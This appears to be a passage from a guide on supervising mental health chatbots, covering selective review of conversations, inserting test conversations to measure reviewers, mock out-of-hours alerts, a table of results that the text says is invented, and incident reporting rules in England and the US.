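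Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental health clinicians, mostly Australian, for *Balancing risks and benefits* and showed them a demonstration in which a patient tells a chatbot he feels suicidal. One clinician asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?" A service should be able to name the person on duty who would follow up.

### Is reading everything less safe?

Scult and colleagues call full review impractical and argue that it may "paradoxically reduce safety". Vigilance research supports reading a selection instead, but only if it includes nearly all the serious cases.

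Take 2,000 conversations, of which 20 are serious. Serious cases make up 1% of the full pile, so on the laboratory figures a reviewer who reads everything would find 70% of them. If software selects a smaller pile in which one conversation in ten is serious, the reviewer would find 84% of the serious cases in it:

| What the reviewer reads | Serious cases in the pile | Serious cases found |
|---|---|---|
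| Everything | 20 | 14 |
| A selection that catches 90% of serious cases | 18 | 15 |
| A selection that catches 50% of serious cases | 10 | 8 |

Selective reading finds more serious cases than reading everything only if the software catches more than 83% of them (0.70 ÷ 0.84). The miss rates behind this figure come from people searching images, so there will also be a break-even point for conversations, but it could be quite different.

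Grow Therapy has not published this figure for its own coach, and the fourfold difference it found between flagged and unflagged conversations was in general quality. Ash's classifier reached 85% or less in its audit, which is barely above break-even at best. Grow Therapy may well be right that nobody can read 350,000 conversations carefully, but that does not show that reading fewer of them is safer.

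A small service can read flagged conversations first and then read the rest in short sessions.

### What patients keep from the tool

Reviewers can judge only what patients write. One clinician told Hipgrave and colleagues that some patients say "I'm fine" for about ten sessions before the real problem emerges. A patient who can hide distress from a therapist in person can easily hide it from an app, especially if she knows her therapist can read the messages.

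Many patients also use chatbots that their clinicians cannot see. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 499 American adults who said they had a mental health condition. Nearly half had used a chatbot for psychological support in the past year. The survey does not show how many patients use a general chatbot alongside one their service monitors.

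*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) suggests why patients might hide things from a clinician. It reports interviews with 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions who had used general chatbots for support. Participants valued the lack of judgement and being able to disclose things at their own pace, but thought chatbots inadequate for suicidal thoughts or trauma. Their awareness of these limits is encouraging, though what people say calmly in an interview may not predict what they do in a crisis. The study did not compare monitored with unmonitored tools, so it cannot show how many patients hide things from a clinician.

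Leanne might also turn to ChatGPT if her app stops reassuring her about her manager. Mokhtar and colleagues note that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be especially prone to harmful AI use because seeking reassurance can be one of their compulsions. Scult and colleagues accept that clients could get round a therapist's block by using a general-purpose model. In their experience, clients generally recognise the benefits of a supervised tool, but the paper gives no figures.

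At assessment and every few sessions, the PWP should ask, "Do you talk to any other chatbot about how you're feeling? What does it help with?" A patient who expects disapproval will probably say no, so the question should sound as ordinary as one about sleep. Twice a year, the service can run a short anonymous survey asking whether patients have left something out because a clinician might read it. If a third say yes, the service should not treat conversations that raise no concerns as evidence that patients are safe.

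### Inserting known bad conversations

Airports already test their screeners during ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* describes software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend further training.

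A mental health service can do the same with conversations. A senior clinician who does no reviewing writes roughly 40 test conversations every three months. Half contain signs of suicidal danger, some of them indirect. The rest contain friendly but harmful advice, such as help with avoiding the office phone. The clinician gives each conversation realistic spelling and a believable history, then adds them to the review queue a few at a time. They should be hard to tell from real ones. In the mammography study, no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case.

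Staff should know that tests happen but not when. If a reviewer tries to contact an invented patient, the system must reveal the test before anyone calls an ambulance. The service must also keep test conversations out of patients' records and its estimates of how often the app goes wrong.

A service should not insert too many test conversations. If every tenth conversation is a test, reviewers will find faults more easily than in ordinary work, and the results will overstate how well they normally find them. A service that reads 300 conversations a week reads about 3,900 in three months, so 40 tests make up about 1% of the total.

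Test cases are mainly useful for measuring how well reviewers detect problems, because it is uncertain whether they improve detection. In the laboratory study of rare targets, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more targets but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Where a miss would be most serious, a second independent reading is the safer choice.

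### Mock alerts, response times and second readings

A service can test its out-of-hours cover by having a tester type "everyone would be better off without me" into a test account at 2:40 on a Sunday morning. The account lists the tester's own phone number, and the tester records when the crisis screen appears, when the duty phone rings and when a clinician calls. The test can expose a classifier that raises no alert or a rota that leaves an alert unread. The service should warn any outside crisis team beforehand, and run some tests at shift changes and on public holidays.

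For real alerts, the service should measure the time until a person first speaks to the patient, not counting voicemail. An average would leave out patients staff never spoke to, so the service should report the share of patients it spoke to within an hour, within a day and not at all.

Each quarter, two reviewers should also rate the same 100 conversations independently, and the service should calculate their kappa. The service still needs the inserted conversations because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

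The service runs the last test after an incident. Suppose the app tells a patient that she can safely double her dose of sleeping tablets, and nothing flags the exchange. The service should search all its unflagged conversations since the last software update for similar advice, using search terms that include brand names and misspellings. Clinicians then read every match, plus a random 100 of the other conversations in case the search terms were too narrow.

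### Three months of results

The targets here are suggestions for a service with 1,000 patients and a duty clinician at all hours. The results are invented.

| Test | Target | Result | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find inserted conversations with suicidal danger | 19 of 20 | 19 | They read too fast or for too long; check their hours first |
| Reviewers find inserted conversations with harmful advice | 16 of 20 | 9 | They judge tone over content; train them with examples |
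| Clinician calls within 15 minutes of a mock alert, weekday office hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | The alert software or duty phone is faulty; fix it that day |
| The same, nights and weekends | 6 of 6 | 3 | The rota or its backup does not work |
| Clinician speaks to the patient within an hour of an alert about real danger | 126 of 180 | 81 | Phone numbers are out of date, or patients ignore unknown callers |
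| Agreement between two reviewers (kappa) | 0.6 | 0.41 | The scoring rules are unclear; rewrite them and repeat the test |
| Similar faults found after an incident | 0 | 11 | The fault affects many patients; stop that function and contact them |

Two of these failures call for immediate changes to the app. The service should switch off open-ended chat at night and at weekends until every mock alert gets a call on time, and it should stop the function that gave the medication advice. Patients can keep using the rest of the app while staff fix the other failures.

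Good results on small tests are weak evidence. A check that succeeds six times out of six could still have a true failure rate of nearly 40%, and reviewers who catch 19 out of 20 dangerous conversations in a test could still find only three-quarters of them in the long run. The service should combine a year of results before it relaxes any oversight. It should not rank individual reviewers on a handful of inserted cases each, since the difference between eight and ten out of ten is often luck.

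### Reporting incidents

Staff need to know what counts as an incident before they can report one. A workable definition is any event in which the tool, or the people supervising it, harmed a patient or could have done so. This includes harmful advice, missed danger, unanswered alerts and loss of access to help. A failed mock alert also counts, because the same failure could have harmed a real patient.

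Whoever discovers the incident makes sure the patient is safe, then tells the treating clinician and the clinical safety officer the same day. Someone should save the full conversation, the software version, the alert log and the record of who read what, before the supplier's next update makes the fault impossible to reproduce. In England, reports then go to several places:

- The patient, or the family after a death, hears from the service what happened. For serious harm this is a legal duty.
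- The supplier needs to know the same day, since other services may have the same fault.
- NHS services record the event, including near misses, in the national Learn from Patient Safety Events system.
- The MHRA takes reports about medical devices, including software, through its Yellow Card scheme.
- The Information Commissioner's Office must hear within 72 hours about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk.

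In Great Britain, the manufacturer of a medical device must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. If the supplier sells its chatbot as a wellbeing product instead, the contract should still require it to investigate incidents and share its findings.

American hospitals and many outpatient facilities must report a death that a medical device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. A therapist in private practice has no such duty but can report voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme. These rules do not suit chatbots well, because harm may build up over weeks of conversation without any obvious malfunction. At a meeting in November 2025, FDA advisers called for clear ways for clinicians and patients to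 report adverse events from generative AI devices. Two speakers there from the consultancy Healthsperien asked for a national registry of safety and effectiveness in everyday use, which would let clinics learn about faults already seen elsewhere.
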